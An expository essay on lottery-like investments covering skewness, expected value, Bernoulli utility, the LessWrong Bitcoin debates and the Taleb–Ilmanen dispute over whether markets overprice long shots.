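# Lottery-like investing: when high-variance bets can be rational and where the case for them fails

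## What makes an investment lottery-like

A lottery-like investment is cheap relative to its largest payoff, usually loses money, and rarely pays many times its price. Penny stocks, the shares of very small companies that trade for a few dollars or less, are a familiar example. Obscure cryptocurrencies often qualify too. So do far out-of-the-money call options, which give the holder the right to buy a share at a price well above today's and expire worthless unless the share rises past that price. A prediction-market contract on an unlikely event might cost two cents and pay a dollar if the event happens.

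Someone who buys one such asset will probably lose the money. Whether buying it can still be rational is an old problem in decision theory and a practical one in finance. Defenders cite the average return, the small size of the possible loss, the effect of holding many such positions at once, goals that nothing safer could reach, or simply a liking for small chances of large gains. These arguments rely on different, easily confused properties of the bet and the person making it.

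### From lottery tickets to stocks

Kumar (2009), in *Who Gambles in the Stock Market?*, began by listing the distinctive features of state lottery tickets. Their price is very low relative to the jackpot. Their payoffs have extremely high variance, so outcomes can lie very far from the average. The payoffs are also positively skewed, with a tiny chance of a huge reward and a large chance of a small loss. The expected return is negative, so buyers as a group get back less than they pay.

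No stock comes close to a jackpot's ratio of reward to cost, so Kumar looked for stocks that share these features in a milder form. A stock qualifies if its share price is below the market median and its volatility and skewness are both above the median. Kumar measured idiosyncratic volatility and skewness, using six months of daily returns after removing the part of each stock's movement that market-wide factors explain. About 13 percent of US stocks in the 1991–1996 sample met all three conditions, but together they made up only 1.25 percent of the market's value. A University of Texas at Austin press release, *Investors who gamble in the stock market have same characteristics* (2009), described them more simply for lay readers as stocks that trade for less than $5 and whose past returns have swung widely and included some very large gains.

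Share price differs from the other two conditions because it doesn't change the bet itself. A person with $200 can buy one share at $200 or a hundred at $2, and if the two stocks have the same percentage returns, the bets are identical. Kumar included price because people looking for cheap bets tend to choose low-priced stocks. Volatility also affects how investors see a stock, since a past jump seems more likely to happen again if the stock is volatile. Kumar concedes that the three conditions identify stocks that look like lotteries, which may not be the stocks with the best chance of a large future gain. Some later studies use a single measure. *Trust and Lottery-Related Anomalies* (2026) uses MAX, a stock's largest daily return over a month, and then repeats the analysis with idiosyncratic skewness instead.

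An asset can be lottery-like without a negative expected return, though state lotteries usually have one. Neither the definition at the start of this section nor Kumar's conditions for stocks require one. Whether buyers of stocks that meet those conditions have gained or lost on average has to be determined from data.

### A one-dollar ticket

Suppose that a ticket costs $1, pays $100 with probability 2 percent, and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value is the average outcome, each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

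0.02 × $100 + 0.98 × $0 = $2.

The edge is the expected profit per dollar staked. Here the buyer pays $1 for something worth $2 on average, so the edge is 100 percent. The net odds, written *b*, are the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins, which is 99, because the winner receives $100 and has paid $1. For any ticket that wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses the whole stake,

edge = *p*(*b* + 1) − 1.

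A second ticket might have the same price and the same $100 prize, but a 1 percent chance of winning. Its expected value is $1, equal to its price, so it is a fair bet with zero edge, whereas the first ticket is a very favourable one.

No buyer of the favourable ticket receives its mean payoff of $2. On average, one buyer in fifty gets $100 and the rest get nothing, so the median and most likely payoffs are both zero. Doubling the twin's chance of winning raises the mean from $1 to $2 but leaves the median and most likely payoffs at zero. Someone who buys one ticket and loses therefore learns almost nothing about whether it was a good bet.

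### Variance, skewness and edge

Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. With the favourable ticket, a win lies $98 above the mean and a loss lies $2 below it, so the variance is

0.02 × 98² + 0.98 × 2² = 196.

Volatility is the square root of that, or $14.

Variance treats a distance above the mean and the same distance below it alike. Skewness does not. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider (2022), in *Skewness Preferences*, use the standard measure: express each outcome's distance from the mean in units of volatility, cube it, and take the average. Cubing preserves the sign and greatly enlarges the big distances, so a long right tail produces a large positive number. A win on the favourable ticket lies 7 volatilities above the mean and a loss lies one-seventh of a volatility below it, which gives

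0.02 × 7³ − 0.98 × (1/7)³ ≈ 6.9.

A bet can have high variance without any skewness. A coin toss that wins $15 on heads and loses $13 on tails has an expected profit of $1 and a variance of 196, the same as the favourable ticket, but its skewness is zero. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues cite a general result that for any chosen mean, variance and skewness, exactly one two-outcome bet has all three. Their data come from online poker, where bets with the same variance but different skewness occur naturally. When two players have put all their chips in and only the remaining cards matter, one may have a 20 percent chance of winning the pot and the other an 80 percent chance. Both face the same variance, but the underdog's skewness is +1.5 and the favourite's is −1.5.

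Skewness does not settle the edge either, as a third ticket shows, one that costs $1 and pays $100 with probability half a percent.

| Bet | Possible profits | Edge | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, $13 at risk | +$15 or −$13, equally likely | 8% | 196 | 0 |
| 2 percent ticket | +$99 or −$1 | 100% | 196 | 6.9 |
| 1 percent ticket | +$99 or −$1 | 0% | 99 | 9.8 |
| Half-percent ticket | +$99 or −$1 | −50% | 50 | 14.0 |

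Among the three tickets, skewness rises as the bet gets worse. An investor who chose by skewness alone would buy the ticket that loses half the stake on average.

People still confuse variance with skewness because the two can only rise or fall together when a single-prize ticket's price and mean payoff are fixed. Suppose the ticket costs $1 and pays $2 on average. If it pays $4 half the time, its variance is 4 and its skewness is zero, while if it pays $1,000 with probability 0.2 percent, its variance is nearly 2,000 and its skewness is 22. The coin toss is an exception only because it puts $13 at risk instead of $1. *Utility and the Skewness of Return in Gambling* generalizes this by showing that, for a bet with a single prize, the mean and either the variance or the skewness are enough to express the gambler's expected utility.

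The expected return on a real lottery ticket can be positive or negative. Abrams and Garibaldi (2010), in *Finding good bets in the lottery, and why you shouldn't take them*, calculated after-tax expected returns for particular drawings. A $1 ticket had an expected return of +30 percent in the Lotto Texas drawing of 7 April 2007 and −26 percent in the Mega Millions drawing of March 2007, which had an advertised jackpot of $390 million. The difference was largely due to the number of tickets in play. Texas had 4.2 million tickets for 25.8 million possible combinations, so a winner would probably have kept the whole jackpot. Mega Millions had 212 million tickets for 176 million combinations, so a winner would probably have had to share it. By Abrams and Garibaldi's formula, the chance at the jackpot was worth about $1.21 per ticket in Texas and about 58 cents in Mega Millions.

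Investments that don't look like gambling can also have positively skewed returns. Xiong and Idzorek (2019) cite a finding by the finance researcher Hendrik Bessembinder that the best-performing 4 percent of listed US companies account for the US stock market's entire net gain since 1926, while the rest collectively matched Treasury bills.

### What the money is worth to its owner

The expected value of a lottery ticket is the same whoever holds it. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected to valuing tickets this way in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954). In his example, a very poor man obtains a ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli judged that the poor man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish to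 refuse to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, the ticket is not worth the same amount to everyone.

Bernoulli's remedy was to average the utility of the outcomes instead of the money. A utility function measures how much each level of wealth is worth to a person. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the person's existing wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. On this scale, going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000. The curve flattens as wealth grows, so losing a given sum hurts more than winning it helps, which economists call risk aversion.

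Under logarithmic utility, even a fair bet leaves a player worse off. Bernoulli imagined two players with 100 ducats each who stake 50 on an even chance, so that each ends with either 50 or 150. That prospect is worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, which is some 13 less than each player had. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, the same bet is equivalent to losing only about 6. By the same calculation, buying the 1 percent ticket, which is also a fair bet, is equivalent to losing about 31 cents for a person with $100 and about 5 cents for a person with $1,000.

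The logarithm is one of many utility functions, and Bernoulli offered it as a description of the usual case. He allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The prisoner may value the extra 2,000 more than a poorer man does.

### Where the probabilities come from

A lottery player can look up the odds of winning, but an investor has no published odds that a penny stock will rise a hundredfold. The nearest substitute is the stock's price.

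Traders buy an asset when they think it is worth more than its price and sell it when they think it is worth less, so the price moves until it reflects what they collectively know. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" all available information. Real markets only approach this ideal, as the economist John Cochrane explains in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize*.

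Suppose a contract on an unlikely event pays $100 and trades at $1. Ignoring interest and compensation for risk, that price implies a chance of about 1 percent. A buyer who puts the chance at 2 percent expects an average return of 100 percent, and disagrees with the market by a factor of two. The buyer may be right, but that return depends on the 2 percent being correct, and the $100 payoff is no evidence that it is.

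### Four questions to keep apart

Abrams and Garibaldi distinguish a good bet, which is any wager with a positive expected return, from a good investment, which must also take account of risk, and both from a good idea, since a person might enjoy playing for reasons unrelated to money. Their "good investment" covers two problems that are worth separating, how much to put in and what happens to wealth over time. That makes four questions about any lottery-like investment:

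- Is the bet favourable? This depends on the price, the payoffs and the true probabilities. The buyer's wealth and tastes have no bearing on it.
- How much should the investor stake? The answer has to bring in wealth, because $1 and $10,000 spent on the same ticket have the same edge and very different consequences. The Kelly criterion, a rule that sets the stake as a fraction of wealth, is one well-known answer.
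- Does the bet build wealth? This concerns what happens to a person's money over a long run of bets, and it matters whether "wealth" means the average across all investors or the result for a typical one.
- Does the bet serve what the investor wants? Bernoulli's prisoner wants his freedom and has little use for a sum that falls short of the price. Someone else may want a comfortable retirement, or a week of pleasant suspense for a dollar.

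## The expected-value argument for a small stake in a long shot

The simplest argument for buying a long shot weighs the likely loss against the size of the possible gain. It has four premises:

1. If the asset succeeds, it will be worth a large sum, *G*.
2. The probability of success is at least *p*.
3. *p* × *G* is greater than the price.
4. The stake is small enough that losing all of it would not hurt the buyer.

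Therefore the buyer should buy. Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the bet is favourable, while premise 4 concerns the stake. If the asset would still be worth something if it failed, *p* × *G* understates its expected value, which strengthens the case.

A buyer can use the argument without knowing the exact probability of success. The break-even chance is the price divided by *G*, and the bet is favourable if the true chance is higher. A $1 asset that might be worth $5,000 is a favourable bet if the chance of that payoff is even slightly above 1 in 5,000. Much of the argument's appeal comes from how low that threshold looks.

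### Bitcoin at 91 cents

The best-documented use of the argument concerns Bitcoin, a digital currency limited by its rules to 21 million coins. Scott Alexander (2018) recalls in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* that members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, began discussing Bitcoin in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern put the chance that Bitcoin would eventually replace a sizeable national currency at between 0 and 0.1 percent. Spreading such a currency's value over 21 million coins gave at least $10,000 a coin. Gwern halved that to $5,000, took 0.05 percent as the middle of the range, and arrived at an expected value of $25 a coin. But he had multiplied by 0.005, which is half a percent. The right sum is

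0.0005 × $5,000 = $2.50.

The conclusion still holds, because an expected value of $2.50 is 2.7 times the price, but the margin for error is ten times smaller. The break-even chance was about 1 in 5,500, and Gwern's estimate was 1 in 2,000, so the coins were a bad buy if the true chance was a third of that estimate. The $25 figure made it look as if the estimate could be more than 25 times too high without changing the conclusion.

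The slip did matter for Gwern's decision about whether to mine coins, that is, to earn new ones by having a computer do calculations for the network. As a stress test, he supposed that a year's mining would yield 74 coins for $30 worth of his time, and that a successful coin would reach only $500. Mining then pays if the chance of success is above 0.08 percent. Gwern concluded that mining passed the test, but his own estimate of the chance was 0.05 percent, which is too low. Seven years after the thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, repeated the mistake when he recalled the estimate as a 0.5 percent chance of $5,000.

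Wei Dai, who had described a similar currency in 1998, replied that anyone who valued a coin at $25 should simply buy some, since they cost less than $2. Gwern agreed in principle but didn't trust the analysis enough to spend more than electricity and time on it, and was short of money anyway. Another commenter replied that he didn't value the coins at $25, then. That objection is partly right, because doubts strong enough to stop a purchase should also lower the estimate of *p*. Being short of money is a better reason for not buying, because it bears on premise 4.

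The blogger Mencius Moldbug, whom Gwern quoted, imagined a bigger prize. If Bitcoin became the world's money, and that money totaled $100 trillion (a figure he admitted was arbitrary), each coin would be worth about $4.8 million. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of this happening, a 90-cent coin would have an expected value of $4.76. Moldbug thought the odds were better than that and recommended buying a few coins, but no more than ten, so a buyer who followed his advice could lose at most about $9.

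The same division can also turn a price into a probability. In November 2013, when Bitcoin was at $360, Jeff Kaufman estimated in *Bitcoin exchange rate as a prediction* (2013) that a coin would be worth about $50,000 if Bitcoin became a major way of handling money. If it would otherwise be worth almost nothing, the price implied a chance of $360/$50,000, or 0.7 percent.

In 2015, when Bitcoin's price was $245, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the rival cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a similar calculation on LessWrong. He gave Bitcoin a 5 percent chance of taking over a tenth of gold's market. All the world's gold was worth about $7 trillion, so success would make a coin worth about $34,000. Five percent of that is $1,700, or about seven times the price. After some argument, Buterin lowered the chance to between 2.5 and 4 percent, but the coin still looked cheap.

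| Version | Price | Value if it succeeds | Chance claimed | Expected value | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, 2011 (corrected) | $0.91 | $5,000 | 0.05% | $2.50 | 1 in 5,500 |
| Moldbug, 2011 | $0.90 | $4.8 million | over 1 in a million | over $4.76 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| Kaufman, 2013 | $360 | $50,000 | none | none | 1 in 139 |
| Buterin, 2015 | $245 | $34,000 | 5% | $1,700 | 1 in 139 |

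A single figure for *G* is a simplification, since Bitcoin could end up at many different prices. *A proposed inefficiency in the Bitcoin markets*, a dialogue on LessWrong, instead uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on $1,000, with 90 percent of the probability between $10 and $100,000. If the curve is exactly normal on that scale, the median is $1,000 but the mean is about $50,000, and nearly nine-tenths of the mean comes from the 5 percent of outcomes above $100,000. Narrowing the 90 percent range to between $100 and $10,000 leaves the median unchanged but cuts the mean to about $2,700.

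### Choosing the probability

Gwern's 0.05 percent is the midpoint of a range that starts at zero, so it is half of the upper limit he chose. An upper limit of 0.03 percent would have been as easy to defend as 0.1 percent, and it would have made the coins worth 75 cents.

Buterin tried to estimate the odds with a reference class, a set of similar cases whose track record can be used when the odds are unknown. A million people pitch companies by saying that capturing just 1 percent of a $700 billion market would make investors rich, so he would give each one at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. He put Bitcoin in a much smaller class, made up of assets that have attracted wide public attention and whose price rests mainly on their use as a store of value. The only others he could think of were gold, silver, land and internet domain names.

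A critic answered that Beanie Babies and Dutch tulips belonged on the list too. The break-even chance is 1 in 139, so Buterin's case needs at least one success for every 139 members of the class. Bitcoin passes easily on his own short list, but it may not if the list includes every collectible people have ever hoarded and every failed private currency. The critic suggested that when someone keeps finding new distinctions that happen to exclude the failures, it is a sign that the class is too narrow. This seems sensible, but it leaves open how wide the class should be.

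### Collecting the prize

Premise 1 gives the value of a coin in a successful future. The buyer has to wait for that future, and still own the coin when it arrives. Suppose that success takes ten years, that the buyer could otherwise earn 5 percent a year, and that each year brings a 5 percent chance of losing the coins through a lost key, a theft or a failed exchange. (The key is the secret number that lets an owner spend the coins, and nobody can replace it.) Gwern's $2.50 then shrinks to

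$2.50 × (1/1.05)¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ $0.92,

which is one cent above the price.

Losses at cryptocurrency exchanges have been common enough to take seriously. Thieves took about $400 million from Mt. Gox, an early exchange. In 2021 a LessWrong author who was recommending new cryptocurrency trades put the yearly loss rate at centralized exchanges at a fraction of 1 percent, and invited critics to bet on whether the exchange FTX would lose a substantial amount of customers' money within a year. The author would have won that bet, but in November 2022 FTX went bankrupt with a shortfall of at least $8 billion. *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026) mentions a $6.3 billion breach at another exchange, Binance, in October 2026.

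An early buyer also had to resist selling, and the expected-value argument for buying includes no rule for when to sell. At $10 a coin, someone who had paid 91 cents already had eleven times the stake. Yudkowsky joked that he regretted not having told everyone to buy at $1, hold at $10 and at $100, sell at $800 just before Mt. Gox collapsed, and put the proceeds into Ethereum until it reached $1,000.

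Buying Bitcoin also took effort. Alexander looked up how to do it, found that it involved a lot of technical work, and gave up. Gwern valued his time at $10 an hour and allowed three hours for setting up mining. If buying had taken as long, ten coins would have cost $9.10 plus $30 of time, for an expected value of $25. A buyer would have needed about 19 coins to break even. A tiny stake makes premise 4 safer, but it also makes these fixed costs harder to recover.

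A favourable bet isn't always worth taking, even when the loss would be harmless. On Gwern's figures, ten coins would be worth $50,000 if Bitcoin succeeded. For someone with $10,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, a 0.05 percent chance of that gain almost exactly offsets the likely loss of $9.10. Buying the coins is then about as good as not buying them, even though the expected profit is 175 percent of the stake. The stake would be about $3 under the Kelly criterion. For someone with $100,000, the same ten coins are clearly worth buying.

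Premise 1 was too pessimistic in one respect. Bitcoin passed $10,000 without replacing any large currency, for reasons Alexander called unclear. Since there were other ways to reach that price, the chance of reaching it was higher than the chance of the scenario Gwern had in mind. Alexander credits Gwern with the right kind of reasoning even though that scenario never happened. That is fair up to a point, but nobody can calculate in advance how much to raise *p* to allow for unforeseen routes.

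### Why attractive offers disappoint

Events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 5 percent chance happen about one time in twenty. A commenter warned Buterin that such a record doesn't carry over to bets, because of what economists call adverse selection. If somebody else will offer better odds on one of those events, it is more likely to be a case where the other side knows something.

Suppose half of all $1 tickets are worth $2, the other half are worth 50 cents, and buyers can't tell them apart. A random ticket is worth $1.25, so a dollar looks cheap. But if sellers can tell the difference, they will keep the good tickets, and every ticket on sale will be worth 50 cents.

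Buterin accepted that a buyer needs some margin of safety and asked how large it should be. He also suggested that Bitcoin might be underpriced because many people who believed in it already had so much of their money in it that buying more would have been reckless, even at a favourable price. He may or may not have been right, but a buyer needs an explanation like this for why well-informed people would pass up a bargain.

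Buyers can make a similar mistake even when sellers know no more than they do. Suppose ten assets each cost $1 and are worth 80 cents. An analyst overestimates five of them by 40 cents and underestimates the other five by 40 cents, so the errors cancel. The analyst buys the five that seem to be worth $1.20, expecting to make 20 percent, and on average loses 20 percent. Picking the assets with the highest estimates means picking the ones the analyst has overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

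Long shots are especially vulnerable to overestimation, because it is easy to get a tiny probability wrong by a factor of ten. An analyst who is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low will overstate the chance about fivefold on average, since the mean of 10 and 0.1 is roughly 5. This happens even before the analyst picks the most promising cases.

When good bets are rare, an investor who judges most bets correctly can still lose money. Suppose 100 long shots cost $1 each, 10 of them are worth $2 and the other 90 are worth 50 cents. An investor who judges each one correctly four times out of five will buy 8 of the good ones and 18 of the bad ones. These are worth 96 cents each on average, which is less than the investor paid.

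The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar bets, moving rougher estimates further. A very rough estimate valued Gwern's coin at 2.7 times its price, and a modest correction would have eliminated the expected gain. Buterin's estimate of seven times the price could withstand a larger correction, but only if one accepts his reference class.

### Single bets and policies

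In January 2018, when Alexander looked back at the 2011 thread, ten bitcoins were worth $116,000. A survey of his blog's readers had found that 9 percent had made at least $1,000 from cryptocurrency. Among readers who came from LessWrong, 15 percent had made over $1,000 and 3 percent over $100,000. Alexander called these results mediocre, because $10 invested when people on the forum first recommended Bitcoin would have made a fortune. He gives no figure for readers who lost money.

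Alexander thought the failure was mostly a failure to act. Many readers, himself included, were convinced by the case for buying but did nothing. In 2016 he advised his father to buy Ethereum. His father made a hundred times his money, but Alexander never got round to buying any himself.

Alexander also defended the argument itself. He wrote that arguments from extreme upside sound strange and almost always leave people who follow them worse off, but that only one has to be right for those people to end up ahead of everyone else. Following Moldbug's advice meant risking about $10, which made sense as long as Bitcoin had a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Most people in the discussion seemed to accept that it did.

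Yudkowsky disagreed that there was much to regret about missing Bitcoin. He pointed out that many people look for profitable investments full time, and nearly all of them had stayed out of Bitcoin too. He also asked what general way of thinking would have led someone to buy it in 2011 without leading to many bad purchases elsewhere. A person more willing to gamble on tiny chances would already have lost money on three or four other supposed 5,000-fold opportunities and passed on Bitcoin when it came along. He added that the people who did buy early had not been irrational.

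Three or four failures don't undermine the financial argument. If every ticket costs $1 and a winner pays $5,000, one success covers its own cost and that of 4,999 failures. Someone who bought four losing tickets and then Bitcoin would have come out $4,995 ahead. Yudkowsky's point therefore depends either on discouragement, which is a real but psychological problem, or on thousands of other opportunities having looked just as good.

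There may well be thousands of such tickets. At the break-even chance of 1 in 5,000, someone who buys ten has a 0.2 percent chance of at least one win. A hundred tickets raise that to 2 percent, and 5,000 tickets to 63 percent. One success is enough, as Alexander says, but most people would never have one in their lifetime. Buying more tickets also doesn't help if each returns less on average than it costs. If 1 in 2,000 succeeds, $5,000 spent on tickets returns $12,500 on average, but if 1 in 20,000 succeeds, it returns $1,250.

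Bitcoin's rise alone is weak evidence that LessWrong was good at finding such tickets, because many groups discuss long shots and this thread became a test case only after the price had risen. At break-even odds, a group that backed ten tickets would almost certainly have no winner, but if 500 groups each backed ten, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one group had a winner. Alexander does give a reason to think that LessWrong was better placed than most. Wei Dai, a contributor, was one of the first people Bitcoin's creator contacted, and another contributor, Hal Finney, was the first person besides the creator to make a Bitcoin transaction.

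Alexander is right that a long run of losses doesn't discredit the policy, and that people who accepted the premises needed a better excuse than inconvenience. But Yudkowsky is right that nobody can adopt a policy of buying only the long shots that succeed, so a buyer has to decide beforehand which ones qualify. For example, someone might spend $10 on each odd investment that technically knowledgeable friends take seriously. At ten a year for ten years, this would cost $1,000. If a success pays $116,000, the policy breaks even when the 100 purchases have about a 1 in 116 chance of including a success. That chance is much easier to argue about than the chance that one particular currency will take over the world, and measured returns on other long shots can help to estimate it.

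### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky also joked that Bitcoin was a real-life Pascal's mugging that had paid out. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger threatens to use supernatural powers to torture an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over a few dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a chance the victim gives it, the stranger can name a number of people large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

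The argument for Bitcoin also multiplies a small chance by a huge payoff, but its payoff has a ceiling. By Moldbug's figures, a coin could not be worth more than all the world's money divided by 21 million, so anyone who put the chance below 1 in 5.3 million could decline to buy. Buterin called his own 5 percent estimate only slightly Pascalian. He also noted that giving in to a mugger may encourage more muggings, so paying could do more harm than good. A bitcoin can't be worth less than zero, so the buyer knows the most they can lose.

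Sales pitches come closer to the mugging. Buterin gave the example of start-up founders who argue that even a 0.1 percent chance of building a $100 billion company is worth $100 million. As in the mugging, the person asking for the money chooses the size of the prize, and 0.1 percent sounds too modest to dispute. Adverse selection gives investors a further reason to be wary.

### What the price can settle

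Bitcoin traded at $44,116 late on 5 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin's Dec. 6 Market Reading Shows $44,007.30 Quote and 4.12% Gain* (2026). That is about 48,000 times its price in early 2011. Ten coins bought then for $9.10 would be worth more than $440,000 at the December price.

Later buyers' results depend on when they bought. *Current price of Bitcoin for Dec. 2, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) gives a price of $59,818 for that morning, $78,034 a month earlier and $91,288 a year earlier. Someone who bought a year earlier has lost about a third of the money. A reader who followed Alexander's lesson and bought in January 2018 now has 3.8 times the stake, a return of about 16 percent a year.

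Bitcoin could still fail. Its price fell from $61,243 on 1 December to $43,303 on 5 December. In *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, Berkowitz (2026) attributes the drop to fears about the cryptography that protects Bitcoin, after reports of advances by AI companies. Kaufman had listed this danger in 2013, writing that bitcoins could lose all their value if the mathematics behind the cryptography turned out to be easier to crack than people believed.

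Even a settled price would not show what Bitcoin's chance of success was in 2011. At 1 in 2,000, the coins were a good buy that would probably have lost money, while at 1 in 20,000 they were a bad buy that happened to make some people rich. Success is ten times as likely at the first odds as at the second, so it would be real evidence for the higher chance to anyone who had chosen Bitcoin as a test in advance. Most people who discuss the 2011 thread today chose it because they already knew how it had turned out, so they can't treat its success as the same kind of evidence.

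## Limited loss and large gain: what an asymmetric payoff does and does not show

A limited loss and a large possible gain don't by themselves make a bet good, because its value also depends on how likely the gain is. People often recommend a long shot without estimating that likelihood. They argue, often correctly, that the buyer can lose only the stake, while the gain could be many times larger and may have no ceiling.

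How likely it has to be depends on the net odds, *b*. The break-even probability is

*p* = 1/(*b* + 1).

At net odds of 99, the break-even chance of winning is 1 percent, so the 2 percent ticket in the earlier example is a good buy and the half-percent ticket, with the same asymmetry, is a bad one. Raising the price reduces the average return per dollar just as lowering the chance of winning does. If the 2 percent ticket cost $4, a winner would still make 24 times the stake, but buyers would lose half their stake on average.

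Even an unlimited possible gain doesn't by itself make a bet favourable. A share price has no upper limit, but very high prices are very unlikely, and in any ordinary model the average payoff of a call option on the share is finite. A buyer who pays more than that average has made an unfavourable bet.

When payoffs are asymmetric, the most likely outcome is a poor guide to whether a bet is worth making. CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, recounts an example from the trader and writer Nassim Taleb in which a trader thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The two positions are consistent if the market has an 80 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 20 percent chance of falling 10 percent, because its average move is then a fall of 1.2 percent.

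The finance writer Richard Meadows weighed the possible gain against its probability when he recommended Bitcoin at about $20,000 on his website, The Deep Dish. He thought it would probably fail. If it became worthless in four out of five possible worlds, he wrote, it would have to return at least five times its price in the fifth. He said these numbers were only illustrative. His mildest version of success was any rise up to tenfold, which includes returns below the fivefold he needed.

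### Small losses, repeated

The limit on the loss applies to each bet, so losses can add up over repeated bets. Suppose someone spends $100 a month for ten years on tickets that pay 100 times their price, for a total stake of $12,000. If each ticket has a half-percent chance of winning, the buyer has a 55 percent chance of losing the entire stake. A single win pays only $10,000, so the buyer needs at least two wins to come out ahead, and the chance of that is 12 percent. If each ticket has a 2 percent chance of winning, the chance of coming out ahead rises to about 69 percent.

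### Why options gain from volatility

Options are the standard example of an asymmetric payoff. Suppose a share costs $100 and will end the month at either $80 or $120, with equal probability. A call option to buy it at $110 will pay either $10 or nothing, so it is worth $5 on average. If the two possible prices are $60 and $140 instead, the option will pay $30 or nothing and is worth $15. The share's average price is $100 in both cases, but doubling the swings triples the option's value because a larger rise increases the payoff, while the option still pays nothing if the share falls.

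A payoff with this upward curve is called convex. A put option, which gives the right to sell at a fixed price, is also convex, but it gains when the price falls.

The seller can make the same calculation, however. Once traders expect the larger swings, the option will cost about $15, and the buyer will gain nothing extra from its convexity. Traders describe an option's price by its implied volatility, the volatility at which that price would be fair. On average, the buyer profits only if the asset turns out to be more volatile than the price implied.

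### The barbell

Taleb's barbell strategy puts most of an investor's wealth in very safe assets, such as Treasury bills, and a small part in highly convex bets, with nothing in between. An investor with 90 percent in bills that yield 2 percent can't lose more than 8.2 percent in a year, even if the bets lose everything.

Whether the strategy makes money depends on what the long shots return. If the other 10 percent doubles on average, the whole portfolio gains 11.8 percent a year, but if it halves on average, the portfolio loses 3.2 percent. The limit on each year's loss doesn't prevent a large cumulative loss. An investor who refills the risky part every January and has ten years without a winner will lose 57 percent of the portfolio.

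The barbell therefore protects against a single disaster whatever the prices are, but the case for it as a way to get richer also requires that markets underprice extreme events. Taleb thinks they do, because investors hate steady small losses even more than an occasional catastrophe. If so, they would avoid buying options that usually expire worthless, which would keep those options cheap.

### Ilmanen against Taleb

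Ilmanen (2012), in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, surveyed the evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Selling insurance against crashes and selling assets with a small chance of a huge gain had both been profitable over long periods, while buyers of either had done poorly. Within every major asset class, speculative investments had earned less for their risk than safer ones.

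Ilmanen explained the two patterns differently. Crash insurance pays out when people most need money, so a rational buyer will accept a loss on average, just as a homeowner does with fire insurance. The high price of lottery-like assets seemed to him more like the result of a mistake or a taste for gambling. In the section "Volatility selling (on equity indices)" of his earlier book, *Expected Returns*, he puts the implied volatility of index options 2 to 4 percent above the volatility that follows. He also warns that option sellers did so well between the crashes of 1987 and 2008 partly because there was no crash in those years.

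Taleb (2013), in a published comment on the article, replied that no study had convincingly shown small probabilities to be overpriced in finance. His main complaints were that Ilmanen left the crash of October 1987 out of his option data and ignored bank lending when discussing similar strategies, although it also produces small, steady gains and occasional very large losses. Taleb argued that the losses of 2008, which the International Monetary Fund estimated at over $5 trillion, outweighed everything anyone had ever earned by selling protection against rare events.

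The 1987 crash matters so much because remote options are so convex. By Taleb's figures, doubling implied volatility doubles the price of an option struck at the current market price. It multiplies the price by 27 if the strike is 10 standard deviations away and by 7,686 if it is 20 away. (The figures fit one-month options, with distance measured in daily standard deviations.) Sellers can therefore go bankrupt before the market reaches the strike. The speculator Victor Niederhoffer did, and the options that ruined his fund expired worthless weeks later.

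Taleb also objected to averaging volatilities. Suppose a buyer pays for 10 percent volatility in two periods and gets 4 percent and then 15 percent. The average of 9.5 percent looks like a loss, but if the contract pays according to variance, the buyer gets (4² + 15²)/2 = 120.5 for a price of 10² = 100. Taleb thought evidence from lotteries and racetracks was irrelevant because a ticket's largest payoff is known in advance, while a market crash has no such limit.

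In his response, Ilmanen (2013) accepted the point about variance but said it affected only one chart. He had wanted to include the 1987 crash, but the option indices he had started a few years later. He cited academic studies that include it and still found deeply negative long-run returns for buyers of out-of-the-money index options. A sample that contains both 1987 and 2008 might even have too many crashes to be typical. He also denied advising anyone to sell insurance, since sellers lose money at the worst times.

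Ilmanen's argument is stronger for commonly traded options, but data can't settle the matter for the most remote ones. Taleb says that an option 12 standard deviations away returns 5,000 times its daily cost if the market moves that far. Its buyer breaks even if such a day comes once in 5,000 trading days, or about 20 years. At 20 standard deviations, the option returns 230,000 times its daily cost, so the buyer breaks even if such a day comes about once in 900 years. No market records are long enough to show whether such days come every 500 years or every 2,000.

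That uncertainty undermines the claim that remote options are cheap as much as the claim that they are overpriced. Ilmanen asked at what price, if any, Taleb would consider them a bad deal. Since 1987, sellers have charged a higher implied volatility for far out-of-the-money index puts than for puts with strikes near the market price, which suggests that they have at least partly allowed for crashes.

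Later evidence hasn't settled whether buying puts makes money over time. Jakab (2020) reported in *How to Hedge a Coronavirus* that Universa, an investment firm with which Taleb was affiliated, made huge gains in February 2020 without predicting the epidemic. But those gains have to cover the puts that expired worthless in the preceding years, so one month isn't enough to tell. In an exchange on Econlib (2015), a defender of Universa's strategy complained that believers in efficient markets could dismiss any profit as luck or as a reward for taking risk.

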